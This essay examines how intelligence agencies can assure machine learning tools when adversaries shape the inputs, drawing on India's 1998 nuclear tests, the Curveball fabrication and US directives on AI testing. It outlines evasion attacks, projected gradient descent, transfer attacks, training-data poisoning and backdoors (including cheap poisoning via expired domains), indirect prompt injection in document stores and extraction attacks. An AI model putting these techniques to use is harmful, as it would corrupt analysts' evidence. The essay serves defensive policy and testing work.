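# Assurance of machine learning in intelligence analysis when inputs may be deceptive

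## What assurance means when an opponent chooses the input

Intelligence agencies use machine learning to search satellite images, transcribe and translate speech, summarize reports and, more recently, draft parts of the judgments that go to policymakers. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence others can check, that a system will do what its users rely on it for under stated conditions. For the United States intelligence community (IC), the 18 organizations that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, the conditions are the hard part of this definition because much of the material its analysts read comes from governments and groups that want to mislead them.

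A commercial buyer usually tests a model on a sample of the inputs it expects in use. The average error on that sample is a good forecast as long as future inputs resemble the test inputs, but an intelligence agency's opponent has no reason to keep them similar. Suppose a detector finds nearly every missile launcher in the test pictures but misses launchers under one kind of netting. Its average error is low, but an opponent who learns about the netting will buy enough to cover its whole force, and the detector will then miss nearly every launcher. Test results support statistical conclusions only about inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

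People inside the defense and intelligence agencies saw this problem early. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes the aims of a joint working group on attacks against AI. It says that some fields, including cyber defense, need to work out when a percentage is the right measure of risk and when a single rare, catastrophic attack matters more.

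Intelligence differs from commerce in degree, since many companies also face people who want their software to fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the case of ID.me, a company that checks faces for state benefit offices. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks and some with deepfakes. But fraud tends to show up eventually as missing money, and the company can then label the case and retrain. Ground truth, the correct answer against which testers score a model's output, is much harder to get in intelligence, where an agency that is wrong about a weapons site may not find out for years.

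### From collection to the policymaker

Intelligence starts with collecting satellite pictures, intercepted signals, reports from human sources and diplomats, and open material such as the press. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, explains that separate US agencies manage the different collection systems. The raw material is then processed so that people can use it, for example by marking objects in an image or translating an intercepted call into English. Analysts weigh the results against each other and write a judgment, which policymakers usually read without seeing the underlying pictures or intercepts.

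Machine learning is used mostly in processing, because that is where there is too much material for people to review. Best quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the IC's performance after India's 1998 nuclear tests, on the "awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" that nobody had looked at. A detector that scans every image addresses his complaint, but it also determines which images no analyst will open. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check and leaves a record, while a miss leaves none because the analyst never sees the picture, and that difference matters to an opponent.

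Models are now used at other stages too. They can help choose where to aim a sensor, and language models search archives, summarize what they find and draft text. Errors at one stage carry into later ones, so a mistranslated word becomes a fact in a summary and then a supporting point in a draft. By then, the uncertainty that a linguist might have flagged has usually been lost. Analytic standards require analysts to describe how good their sources are, which they can do only if the tools have kept that information.

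### Denial and deception

Denial means hiding what is true from an intelligence service, and deception means showing it something false. Godson and Wirtz (2000) use the terms in much the same way in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, and add that the two go together in practice, because a cover story fails if the truth is in plain view. Bruce (2020), a former CIA officer, defines deception slightly more broadly in his history *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*. He includes "even true but tailored information" fed into intelligence channels to influence a judgment. The addition matters for machine learning because it means that a collection of records can deceive even if every record in it is true.

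India's nuclear tests of May 1998 show how both work. In late 1995, US analysts saw preparations for an underground test in satellite pictures of Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and Washington protested. According to Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, the American ambassador supported the protest by showing Indian officials the imagery, including the vehicle and equipment movements that had revealed the preparations. India called off the test, but its officials had learned from the imagery what American analysts look for.

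Three years later a new government prepared again. By Clark's account, crews worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its old parking spots at dawn. Netting covered the evidence of shafts, and sand and native vegetation covered the sensor cables. Staff on the range used code words over the radio. Scientists travelled in small groups under false identities and wore military fatigues at the site, so that from above they would look like the soldiers who maintained it. Indian diplomats meanwhile told their American counterparts that there would be no surprise tests. The netting was denial, the fatigues were deception, and the parked equipment was a bit of both, since it hid the night's work and made the site look idle. Clark also describes a staged missile test at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles away, that drew the satellites away from Pokhran. This claim rests on press reports from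 the time and deserves less weight.

The IC gave no warning of India's nuclear tests on 11 May, and concealment was only part of the reason. Best notes that the agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and that analysts and policymakers discounted a step that looked irrational to them, although the governing party's manifesto had promised to exercise the nuclear option. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, suggests that India's earlier retreats may have helped convince analysts that it would hold back again. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that satellite imagery could have provided early warning but that nobody analyzed it in time.

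That last finding is a fair argument for automation, because software that reads images without tiring might have helped. But the agencies' best examples of Indian test preparations were the pictures from 1995, so a detector trained on them would have learned the signs that the ambassador had disclosed and that India then took care to remove. Testing the detector on 1995 pictures held back from training would still have given an encouraging result.

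India behaved as an adaptive adversary, an opponent who changes tactics after learning how a system or its defenses behave. Godson and Wirtz treat this kind of learning as a normal part of deception. Feedback on how the target interpreted what it received helps planners adjust the cover story or switch to a backup. They list press leaks, espionage and diplomatic protests among the ways foreign governments have learned about American methods.

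### Where an opponent can act

A threat model describes what an opponent wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along nearly the same lines. Attackers may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or extract information from it (a privacy compromise). They may know everything about the model and its training data ("white-box"), little or nothing beyond what they learn by submitting inputs and seeing outputs ("black-box"), or something in between. What they can change depends on which part of the system they can reach, and for an intelligence tool there are five obvious candidates.

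The scene in front of the sensor is the one place an opponent always controls. An attack there is evasion, the taxonomy's term for altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or identify him as someone else, and have put black and white patches on road signs to mislead a sign classifier. These patterns are harder to design than changes to a digital file because they have to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting and with different cameras. Real attackers may use simpler methods. In one study included in the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimization. A state has more money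 than a phishing gang, but the crews at Pokhran also had considerable success with methods as simple as netting and a plan for parking vehicles.

A collected file gives the opponent finer control, whether the opponent tampers with it in transit or posts it where a collector will pick it up. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for a change to a picture, within a set size limit, that makes the model put the picture in a class the attacker chooses. One standard method, projected gradient descent, does this in small steps. It shifts the pixels in the direction that makes the chosen class more likely, trims the total change to keep it within the limit, and repeats. The result can look unaltered to a person. The same approach works on sound. Researchers have made a recording that is very similar to an existing one but that a speech model transcribes as any text they choose, which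 is a concern for anyone who processes intercepts by machine.

Keeping a model secret offers limited protection. An attacker without access to it can train a substitute, design an attack against that, and use the same attack on the real target, because different models often make similar mistakes. An attacker who can query the target typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Opponents will rarely be able to query a classified system, but many classified systems are probably related to public models that could serve as substitutes.

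An opponent can also attack more slowly by poisoning, which means planting data in a training set (or, in a wider sense, in a document store) so that a system later gives wrong answers. The attacker may aim to degrade a model generally, to change its answer on a few chosen items, or to install a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker has no control over the labels. This is a particular concern in intelligence work because an agency's own staff may label every picture correctly while the opponent decides what there is to photograph. Shipp and colleagues describe a related attack on anomaly detectors that keep learning from live data. The attacker makes the data a little stranger each time, never enough to set off an alert, until the detector treats the strange activity as normal.

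Poisoning can be cheap where training data comes from the open web. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and its domestic and allied partners describes one method. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, some on expired domains. Anyone who buys those domains controls what later users download from them. The guidance estimates that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

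The fourth candidate is the model supplied by an outside developer, where someone in the supply chain may have altered the parameters or code before delivery. The NSA guidance urges buyers to obtain assurances from the developer of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) that its training data contained no known compromised material. This is sensible, but such an assurance doesn't cover compromises the developer hasn't detected, and a capable opponent would try to avoid detection.

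With language models, an opponent can also target the document store. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for each question, so an opponent who gets a document into the store has a chance of getting its content into the answer. The document may contain false claims or a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as material to analyze. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection "indirect" when it arrives through a resource the model uses rather than through the user's prompt, and they describe versions that disable a system, corrupt its answers or leak private data.

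In a privacy attack, an attacker with only query access may be able to infer whether a given item was in the training set, reconstruct parts of that set, or extract details of the model. Beyond the usual concern for personal privacy, an intelligence agency has to protect its training set because it is partly a record of what the agency has managed to photograph and recognize. A stolen or reconstructed model also lets the opponent rehearse its deception, much as the 1995 imagery did for India.

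Defenses against these attacks have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defenses that seemed effective against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. One research team defeated 13 of them by adapting its attacks to each. A few approaches have held up better, notably adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct answers. The usual drawback is some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

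### A misread input and a false one

After an evasion attack on an image model, a person can normally still recognize the original object in the altered image, but the model gets it wrong. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions or inputs differ from those expected. It is the remedy for this kind of failure, and it makes sense to ask a developer for more of it.

Suppose a decoy launcher is good enough that its photograph matches a photograph of a real one. The model reports a launcher, as would a careful analyst. It has read its input correctly, but the input is deceptive. If two different states of the world produce the same file, a model that has only the file cannot distinguish them, and whatever it reports will be wrong about one of them. Better training doesn't help, because the file contains no information about which state produced it. If anything, a robust model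 will make the error more consistently, because it will go on reporting a launcher through haze and bad light. The same problem arises with text, since a translation system can translate a fabricated report without a mistake.

The boundary between the two failures depends on the quality of the sensor. Many decoys are imperfect, and a thermal image or a longer look at the shadows may reveal one. In that case the evidence is in the file, and a better model can find it. An agency can train a model to do this if it has labeled pictures of decoys, but those pictures show only decoys that somebody already caught.

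A good fake is usually exposed by evidence from outside the file. Bruce describes deep underground command posts near Moscow that the Soviet Union disguised as research and development facilities. Any single picture supported the cover story. A US Air Force group uncovered the real purpose in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of imagery and asking about the anomalies. Software could do much of that comparison today, so machine learning can also help catch false inputs. But the gain comes from comparing the file with other evidence, and someone has to suspect deception before looking for that evidence. Bruce also recounts how the IC built up a staff in the habit of suspecting deception in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, but failed to sustain it both times.

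Provenance, the recorded origin and history of a piece of data, closes part of the gap. Cryptographic records can show that nobody has altered an image since a certain camera took it, which rules out many forgeries. They don't help against a staged scene, because an unaltered photograph of a decoy has a valid record. The NSA guidance acknowledges this limit in content credentials, a system of secure metadata for media files, whose metadata alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

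### Tests, evidence and approval

Agencies gather the evidence for assurance through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running the system and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough. Verification means checking the system against its specification, and validation means checking whether a system that meets the specification does what its users need. A launcher detector could pass verification and still fail validation if the specification required it to find launchers in images but the users needed to know where the launchers were.

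The NSA guidance calls for TEVV throughout a system's life, from an impact assessment at the planning stage to audits during operation, with fresh verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. Shipp and colleagues complained in 2020 that most research on defenses looked only at the model, although an attacker could interfere at any stage from data collection to deployment. Tests of a finished model will not reveal, for example, who had access to its training images.

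Accreditation is a formal decision by a responsible body that a system, or the process that produced it, meets a stated standard. It can differ from assurance because an office may approve a system on thin evidence, or withhold approval from a well-tested one for unrelated reasons. The evidence behind an accreditation also describes the opponent as of the date it was granted. When the ambassador showed India the pictures in 1995, any approval that rested on the earlier success at Pokhran would have needed review that same day, even though the satellites and analysts had not changed.

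## The Curveball case and the standards for judging sources

In October 2002 the US intelligence community issued its formal joint judgment on Iraq's weapons programs, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The NIE expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and described mobile facilities for producing them. Both claims were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and it found no evidence of a mobile program. The account of the mobile facilities came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

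The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), prepared for President George W. Bush, traces how Curveball's claims spread so far. Many of the errors arose while people were passing on, counting and summarizing reports. Nobody involved used machine learning, but agencies now use software for some of that work.

### One source, almost 100 reports

Curveball turned up at a German refugee center in 1999, as Prados recounts in *The CURVEBALL Affair*. German intelligence questioned him and sent the results to Defense HUMINT, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handled human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports from him. According to the DIA's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), he claimed to be a project manager who had helped design the mobile production systems. The Germans would not let American officials question him,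 and said he would refuse to speak to them anyway.

Collectors are supposed to vet a source by checking that he had the access he claims, looking into his motives and trying to rule out hostile control. Some of this is possible even when an ally blocks direct access to the source, and the CIA's operations officers routinely attempt it, but Defense HUMINT did not. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were just a "conduit", and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. But analysts can only judge whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and something a person in the source's claimed position could know, and a trained engineer who is lying can pass all three checks.

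Curveball's claims were stated more firmly as they reached more senior officials. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed them to "a single source" and cautioned that the intelligence community could not confirm production. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002, a year after Defense HUMINT stopped issuing reports from Curveball, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had the mobile units.

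Three other human sources each provided one report that seemed to support Curveball's account. An asylum seeker described transportable facilities in June 2001 but recanted in October 2003. Another man, associated with an exile opposition group called the Iraqi National Congress, described mobile laboratories, but the CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May 2002 but didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize which report it applied to. By July his claim was back in finished intelligence, and it later reached the NIE. The third source reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The NIE's drafters cited "multiple sensitive sources", although most of the reporting came from Curveball.

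Analysts also had technical evidence that supported Curveball's account. Facilities he described did exist, UN inspectors had once found Iraqi military documents on "mobile fermentation", and American contractors who copied his design found that it worked. All of this could have been true even if he was lying. A CIA operations officer said at a meeting in December 2002 that the evidence established that he had been to the places he described, but not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also suspected that he had taken some details from published material.

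Satellite imagery contradicted Curveball's account of one site by showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. They likewise took the inspectors' years of fruitless searching as a sign that the units were well hidden.

Analysts were too slow to suspect deception before India's 1998 nuclear tests. In 2002 they suspected it readily, but mainly from the Iraqi government, and this focus protected Curveball, who was deceiving them. An observation can support a hypothesis only if the opposite observation would have counted against it, so pictures of the site cannot test a theory that fits both a clear road and a blocked one.

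The CIA later guessed that Curveball had wanted permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that any organization had directed him. Common Dreams (2011) carried remarks in which he said he had seen a chance to topple the regime. On either account, the opponent was one person with some technical training, so a threat model that listed only hostile governments would have left him out.

### Where the doubts stopped

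Plenty of people did doubt Curveball. The table lists the main warnings and how far each one got, as the WMD Commission reconstructed them.

| Date | Warning | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball, who seemed hungover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said he spoke none. | The officer told CIA officials informally. An email repeating the concern reached supervisors on 4 February 2003. |
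| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him. | The CIA's own analysts on Iraqi biological weapons saw the messages. Analysts at other agencies did not. |
| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out the wall. | Analysts explained it away. |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service saw behavior typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of the reporting. | CIA analysts kept their confidence in him. |
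| Autumn 2002 | Over lunch, a German representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator and had had a breakdown. | The division chief says he told three CIA offices. |
| December 2002 | The operations officer argued that nobody had vetted him properly. | An aide to the CIA's deputy director played this down in a summary, which apparently went no further. |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany cabled that nobody had been able to verify his reporting. | The claims stayed in the Secretary of State's speech to the UN. |

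The division chief told investigators that he had thought the lunch conversation "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the judgment and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". So the officer with the most direct warning didn't know how much depended on the source, while the analysts who did know had already made up their minds about him. Better records would have had to include both the collectors' doubts, for analysts to see, and the judgments that depended on the source, for collectors to see.

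He also said that he had warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, in person shortly before the speech. When Tenet telephoned him the night before it, he said, he had mentioned that the German reporting had problems. Both men disputed this, and McLaughlin said he had "absolutely no recall" of such a discussion. The WMD Commission could not settle this, but it concluded that criticism of Curveball grew milder when officers put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA. It found no evidence that anyone had told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he used Curveball's account at the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

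CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident during a production run. The CIA recalled his reporting that May. Correcting the finished assessments was harder because the intelligence community had no system for recording which sources each one had used.

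### Directives 203 and 206

Congress responded to the faulty NIE in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which led to common standards for analysis. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the version now in use, with amendments that concern annual training and an ombuds for complaints about analysis. Under it, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. The fifth requirement is to follow nine tradecraft standards:

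1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Distinguish the underlying information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyze alternatives.
5. Be relevant to the customer and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment changes, or agrees with, earlier ones.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual information where it is appropriate.

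Directive 206 covers the descriptors that analysts attach to their sources. Factors to consider include a source's access, validation, motivation and possible bias, as well as possible denial and deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the whole source base and explains which sources matter most to the main judgments. Readers of an honest statement in 2002 would have learned that the claim about mobile laboratories depended on one unvetted man whom American officers could not question.

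Directive 203 does not mention AI, although Directive 505, the community's directive on AI, links to it. McMahon (2024), a US government analyst writing at Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the word "methodologies" in the first tradecraft standard is broad enough to require analysts to disclose what an AI tool contributed. McMahon sees a practical problem with this, because analysts may not know which of their inputs a machine has already processed.

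### What a machine's output would have to carry

Suppose an analyst in October 2002 had asked a language model to summarize the reporting on mobile laboratories. The model would have found about a hundred documents, nearly all in agreement. To describe the quality of the sources, it would have had to count people instead of documents, and report that there were four, that one had supplied almost everything, and that another was a known fabricator. A model can do this only if each report carries a source identifier that survives translation and summarizing, and if a warning about a source is attached to every report from that source. Otherwise, repeated claims from one source look like independent confirmation. The WMD Commission noticed this effect in the President's daily briefings, where a steady run of articles made the evidence seem to be mounting even when one source was behind all of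 them.

Agencies keep the identity of sources secret, and in 2001 analysts outside the CIA could not see the messages about Curveball's behavior. A model that searched only the distributed reports would have missed those messages too. A code showing that two reports have the same source, without revealing who he is, would solve part of the problem. Where records remain closed to the model, its output should at least state which kinds it could not search.

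ODNI assigns a range to each of its terms for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is rated separately, according to how good the basis for the judgment is, and analysts may not give a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model's score cannot replace either, because it is usually calculated as if the input were genuine. Suppose a claim is 96 percent likely to be true if the source is honest and 10 percent likely if he isn't, and there is a 60 percent chance that he is honest. The overall likelihood is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 62 percent, which lowers the judgment from "almost certain" to "likely". The chance that a source is honest is hard to estimate because agencies have few confirmed fabricators to learn from. A tool that cannot estimate it should display a warning that its answer holds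 only if the reporting is genuine.

McMahon describes what a tool would need to do to keep evidence separate from assumptions. It would have to cite the original documents, mark which words come directly from them, and be able to report facts without characterizing them. He gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. The output should contain those facts and not only the statement that the suspect drove "evasively". If the tool suggests counter-surveillance, it should cite a basis for the suggestion, and if a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, it should change its findings. In Curveball's case, it was a fact that a wall stood across the path and an assumption that the wall was a trick. A summary that kept only the assumption would have left out the best evidence against him.

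McMahon wants analysts to give a plausible second explanation and the reasons it is weaker than the first. When deception is possible, I'd also require at least one alternative about the source. "Iraq has fewer trailers than we think" is an alternative to the NIE's judgment, but it still takes Curveball at his word. An alternative about the source would be "He is saying this to get asylum", which would lead analysts to check different evidence, such as his travel records.

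Visible reasoning is harder to verify. McMahon cites a NIST principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, but readers can't confirm this from the explanation alone, because a language model can write a sensible rationale for an answer it reached in some other way. A more direct check is to remove a source and rerun the analysis. The deputy director's aide did roughly this in his head when he told investigators that without Curveball the assessment was left with one other human source, "but not much more". Software could repeat this check for every source behind every judgment and show readers the results.

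### Scoring tools against the standards

In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) propose turning Directive 203 into a checklist for software. They rate a tool from 0 to 3 on each of the nine tradecraft standards, where 3 means that it meets the standard. They try this on three existing tools, using ratings they call notional and base on earlier user testing. One tool, which matches chat messages to moving objects in video, gets a 3 for sourcing and a 0 for alternatives. They accept the 0 because its users work in real time and have little chance to consider options. Another, a search and analysis platform called WATCHMAN, scores 2 or 3 on every standard.

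The scorecard can show a buyer what a tool leaves out, but it is weak evidence about deception. WATCHMAN received the top mark for sourcing because it provides information on credibility and has a collection of over 30 sources, but the number of sources matters less than whether they are independent. It received the top mark for alternatives because it provides its "top 20 assessments", but all twenty could depend on the same false report. None of the ratings measures how the tool handles fabricated material. Blasch and colleagues suggest that a user could reasonably trust a tool with mostly certified ratings, which seems too strong when an opponent may be writing the documents.

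McMahon is more cautious. He judges that AI tools "may well be able" to meet the two standards he examines, on assumptions and on alternatives, but he sets out criteria for an experiment and reports no results. He also deliberately leaves out poisoning and prompt injection, so a tool could satisfy all his conditions and still give a faithful, well-cited account of a fabricated report. He worries most about analysts deferring to the tool, because studies of office workers have found that some let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. He would amend Directive 203 to require analysts to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning. He also proposes that two committees imagine future intelligence failures. One would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool, and the other would work out how the tool might contribute to a mistake.

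### Well argued and wrong

Analysis can follow the standards and still be false, as McMahon acknowledges in a note. In December 2002, for example, the deputy director's aide drafted a memorandum on Curveball's reliability. He listed reasons for believing the reporting, cited supporting evidence, admitted that the lack of direct access was a handicap, and mentioned that the Germans might be downgrading their opinion of the source. A grader applying Directive 203 could have given the memorandum decent marks. Accuracy is one of the nine standards, but a grader can check it only once the truth is known, which in Iraq's case was after the invasion.

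Graders also disagree about criteria that don't depend on whether a report's conclusions are true. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 reports withdrawn or revised in the name of objectivity. Several former officials read the three that the CIA had published and found no fundamental flaws in their tradecraft.

The usual reply is that the standards are meant to let a reader see how much a judgment depends on and find its weak point, not to guarantee that it is true. The WMD Commission took roughly this view of the NIE. With an accurate description of the source, policymakers might still have believed Curveball, but they would have known the risk. I find this convincing for human analysts but less so for language models. A person who writes a careful source summary has usually had to look at the sources, whereas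 a model can produce the same summary whether or not it corresponds to anything in the model's processing.

An agency would need to score machine analysis twice, once against the standards for judging sources and once against cases where the agency knows who was lying. The Curveball case is a poor choice for the second test because its outcome is probably in the training data of any model trained on the public web. Better tests would use fabrication cases that never became public, or invented files in which the testers wrote the lies.

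## United States rules for testing intelligence AI

US intelligence agencies must test the AI they use, but none of the main public rules sets a minimum score for a model when an opponent is trying to fool it. Congress passed two statutes on this testing, and ODNI wrote most of the practical detail in a January 2025 directive. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that called for new testing methods and rescinded an earlier memorandum that part of the directive relies on.

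### The two statutes

Section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* comes closest to requiring attack tests. In it, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) until 22 December 2024 to establish policies for acquiring, developing and using AI across the IC, and told the DNI to review them every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating how models perform. Congress listed four things that such guidelines might do:

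- set conditions for continuous monitoring, including when to retrain or retire a model
- document performance objectives and how contracts will enforce them on suppliers
- describe how auditors should examine models
- specify when models should undergo testing for vulnerability to techniques meant to undermine their availability, integrity or privacy.

The last item uses the same three attacker goals as the NIST taxonomy, so it covers evasion, poisoning and the extraction of training data. But the words "such as by" introduce the list, so attack testing is an example of what the guidelines may contain, and a DNI who left it out could argue that they still complied. If the guidelines did include attack testing, they would only have to say when to test. Congress let the DNI decide which attacks to try and what should happen to a model that fails.

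The statute's wording doesn't clearly cover decoys. An inflatable launcher built to fool a human photo interpreter will probably fool a detector too, though its builder may never have thought about AI. On a narrow reading, it isn't a technique "meant to undermine" an AI capability, and a tester who took that reading would alter pixels but never try camouflage netting. Guidelines could avoid the problem by defining an attack by its effect on the model's output, regardless of the opponent's intent.

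*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law, gives the agencies a more direct duty. Each agency's head must "track and evaluate performance" of its AI, whether bought or built in-house. Congress listed eight aspects of performance, including efficacy, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness, but didn't define them or provide measures for them. Resistance to attack isn't on the list, although an agency could reasonably count it under safety or trustworthiness.

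Section 6602 also promotes the reuse of AI systems. By 18 December 2026 the IC's chief information officer must identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could adopt without much modification. Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy that encourages sharing code, models and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). With shared systems, one thorough attack test could serve several agencies, but an opponent who finds a blind spot in a shared detector could exploit it at every agency that uses the detector.

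Congress can change these duties each year through the intelligence authorization act. S. 4615, the bill for fiscal 2027, adds no duties unless it becomes law.

### What Directive 505 requires

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is dated 17 January 2025, 26 days after the deadline in section 3334m and three days before the change of administration. A later technical amendment, unrelated to testing, took account of executive orders that ended federal diversity programs. The directive creates a chief AI officer for the IC and one in each agency. The IC's chief AI officer must establish a risk management framework, which the agencies must use to identify, assess and manage the risks of their AI.

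Each agency must test its AI for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals it chooses. This should catch ordinary problems, such as a drop in accuracy after a sensor is replaced. Whether it catches deception depends on what the agency measures. If an opponent puts netting over its whole launcher force, a detector's score on a labeled test set will stay the same, because the test images haven't changed. The detector's reports from live imagery might fall from forty a month to two, but the agency would see the same fall if the launchers had left the area. To tell the difference, the agency needs another sensor or a human source to locate at least a few of the launchers. The directive does not require such a check.

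It also does not require a new test when an opponent learns how a system works. Agencies must give the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of a planned change to their AI that could seriously affect another agency, and must report unexpected changes as soon as practicable. These duties cover changes to the AI and to the hardware, software and data behind it. If an opponent learned from a leak which camouflage netting to buy, none of those things would change, so the agency would not have to give notice.

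Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, and their own personnel must be able to review and verify the results. This is a weaker check than review by another agency, whose staff would have less reason to defend the tool. Once the IC's chief AI officer designates a central model registry, each agency must enter its models there, and agencies must track a model's provenance throughout its life. If a supplier discovered that somebody had tampered with a model, a good registry would show which agencies were using that model.

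ODNI requires traceability between a model's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Traceability would let an agency find every machine summary that drew on a recalled report, which the CIA could not do for its own assessments after Curveball. It would not have revealed that Curveball was lying, because it records where a report went after it arrived. Directive 206 covers descriptions of the source, and Directive 505 requires, "when relevant", that AI be designed so that analysts can follow Directive 206 and the analytic standards in Directive 203.

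The rules on training data have a similar limit. ODNI must set standards for documenting this data, but the required minimum covers only imputed, augmented or synthetic data, meaning data that developers have filled in, altered or generated themselves. Section 3334m has the same minimum. An opponent is more likely to poison a model through pictures and text that developers gather from outside. ODNI can extend the standards to that material, which would help more against poisoning than the required minimum does.

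Under the directive, staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject what a model recommends. Recipients must be told, for example by a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. This disclosure requirement partly addresses McMahon's concern about undisclosed machine processing. Human review helps less when a model misses something, because the analyst sees nothing to challenge.

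One ODNI classification rule comes close to requiring a privacy test. Each agency must determine whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its outputs normally take the highest classification and tightest handling restrictions of any data it has been exposed to. The rules rarely specify, as this one does, how a weakness found in a model affects the agency's use of it. The directive leaves the method for making this determination to later guidelines.

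### Permission to attack

The ODNI directive addresses attack testing in one sentence, which allows personnel to use "malicious techniques" against their agency's AI only as part of an authorized activity such as testing, and only with advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer. This is a sensible protection for working systems, since a careless test could poison a live document store or take a translation service offline. But the directive doesn't require any agency to attack its own models, and it doesn't specify which attacks to try, how much to assume the opponent knows, or what result counts as a pass.

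An agency can set its own test requirements. For the launcher detector, it might require that the model miss no more than one in twenty launchers hidden by a team with a copy of the model, a month to work and a realistic budget for camouflage. The one-in-twenty limit would mean little without those conditions, because a detector that does well against a team that has never seen it might do badly against one with a copy.

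The approval also has to cover more than one technique, because opponents change their methods when something fails, and testers who needed new permission for each technique would fall behind. Nothing in the text appears to prevent a chief AI officer from approving a whole testing campaign at once.

Each agency must have a process for approving AI before accepting it for a given use, and this is the natural place to set a pass mark for attack tests. The process must ensure that the AI is appropriate for that use. It also covers reuse, so a detector that one agency tested on ships would need another review before a second agency used it on missile launchers. An agency that made passing the attack tests a condition of approval would still have to decide who may waive it.

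Agencies can themselves waive the minimum practices in the risk framework. An agency that issues or renews a waiver must normally report it within three days to the IC's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The waiver is already in effect by then. The directive sets no criteria for granting waivers, no maximum duration and no procedure for overturning them. Some waivers are probably unavoidable, for example when a war breaks out and an agency suddenly needs to translate a language it has neglected. But skipping an attack test would be most dangerous in wartime, because that is when an opponent gains most from deception.

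### What the directive exempts

The broadest exemption covers AI that anyone can use free of charge, if the agency uses it lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as the public. Only the provisions on the risk framework still apply. The directive's rules on testing, audits and registration therefore do not cover an analyst's use of a free chatbot to process foreign news articles. The exemption makes sense for a tool that an agency can neither inspect nor change, but the open web is among the easiest places for an opponent to plant a false claim.

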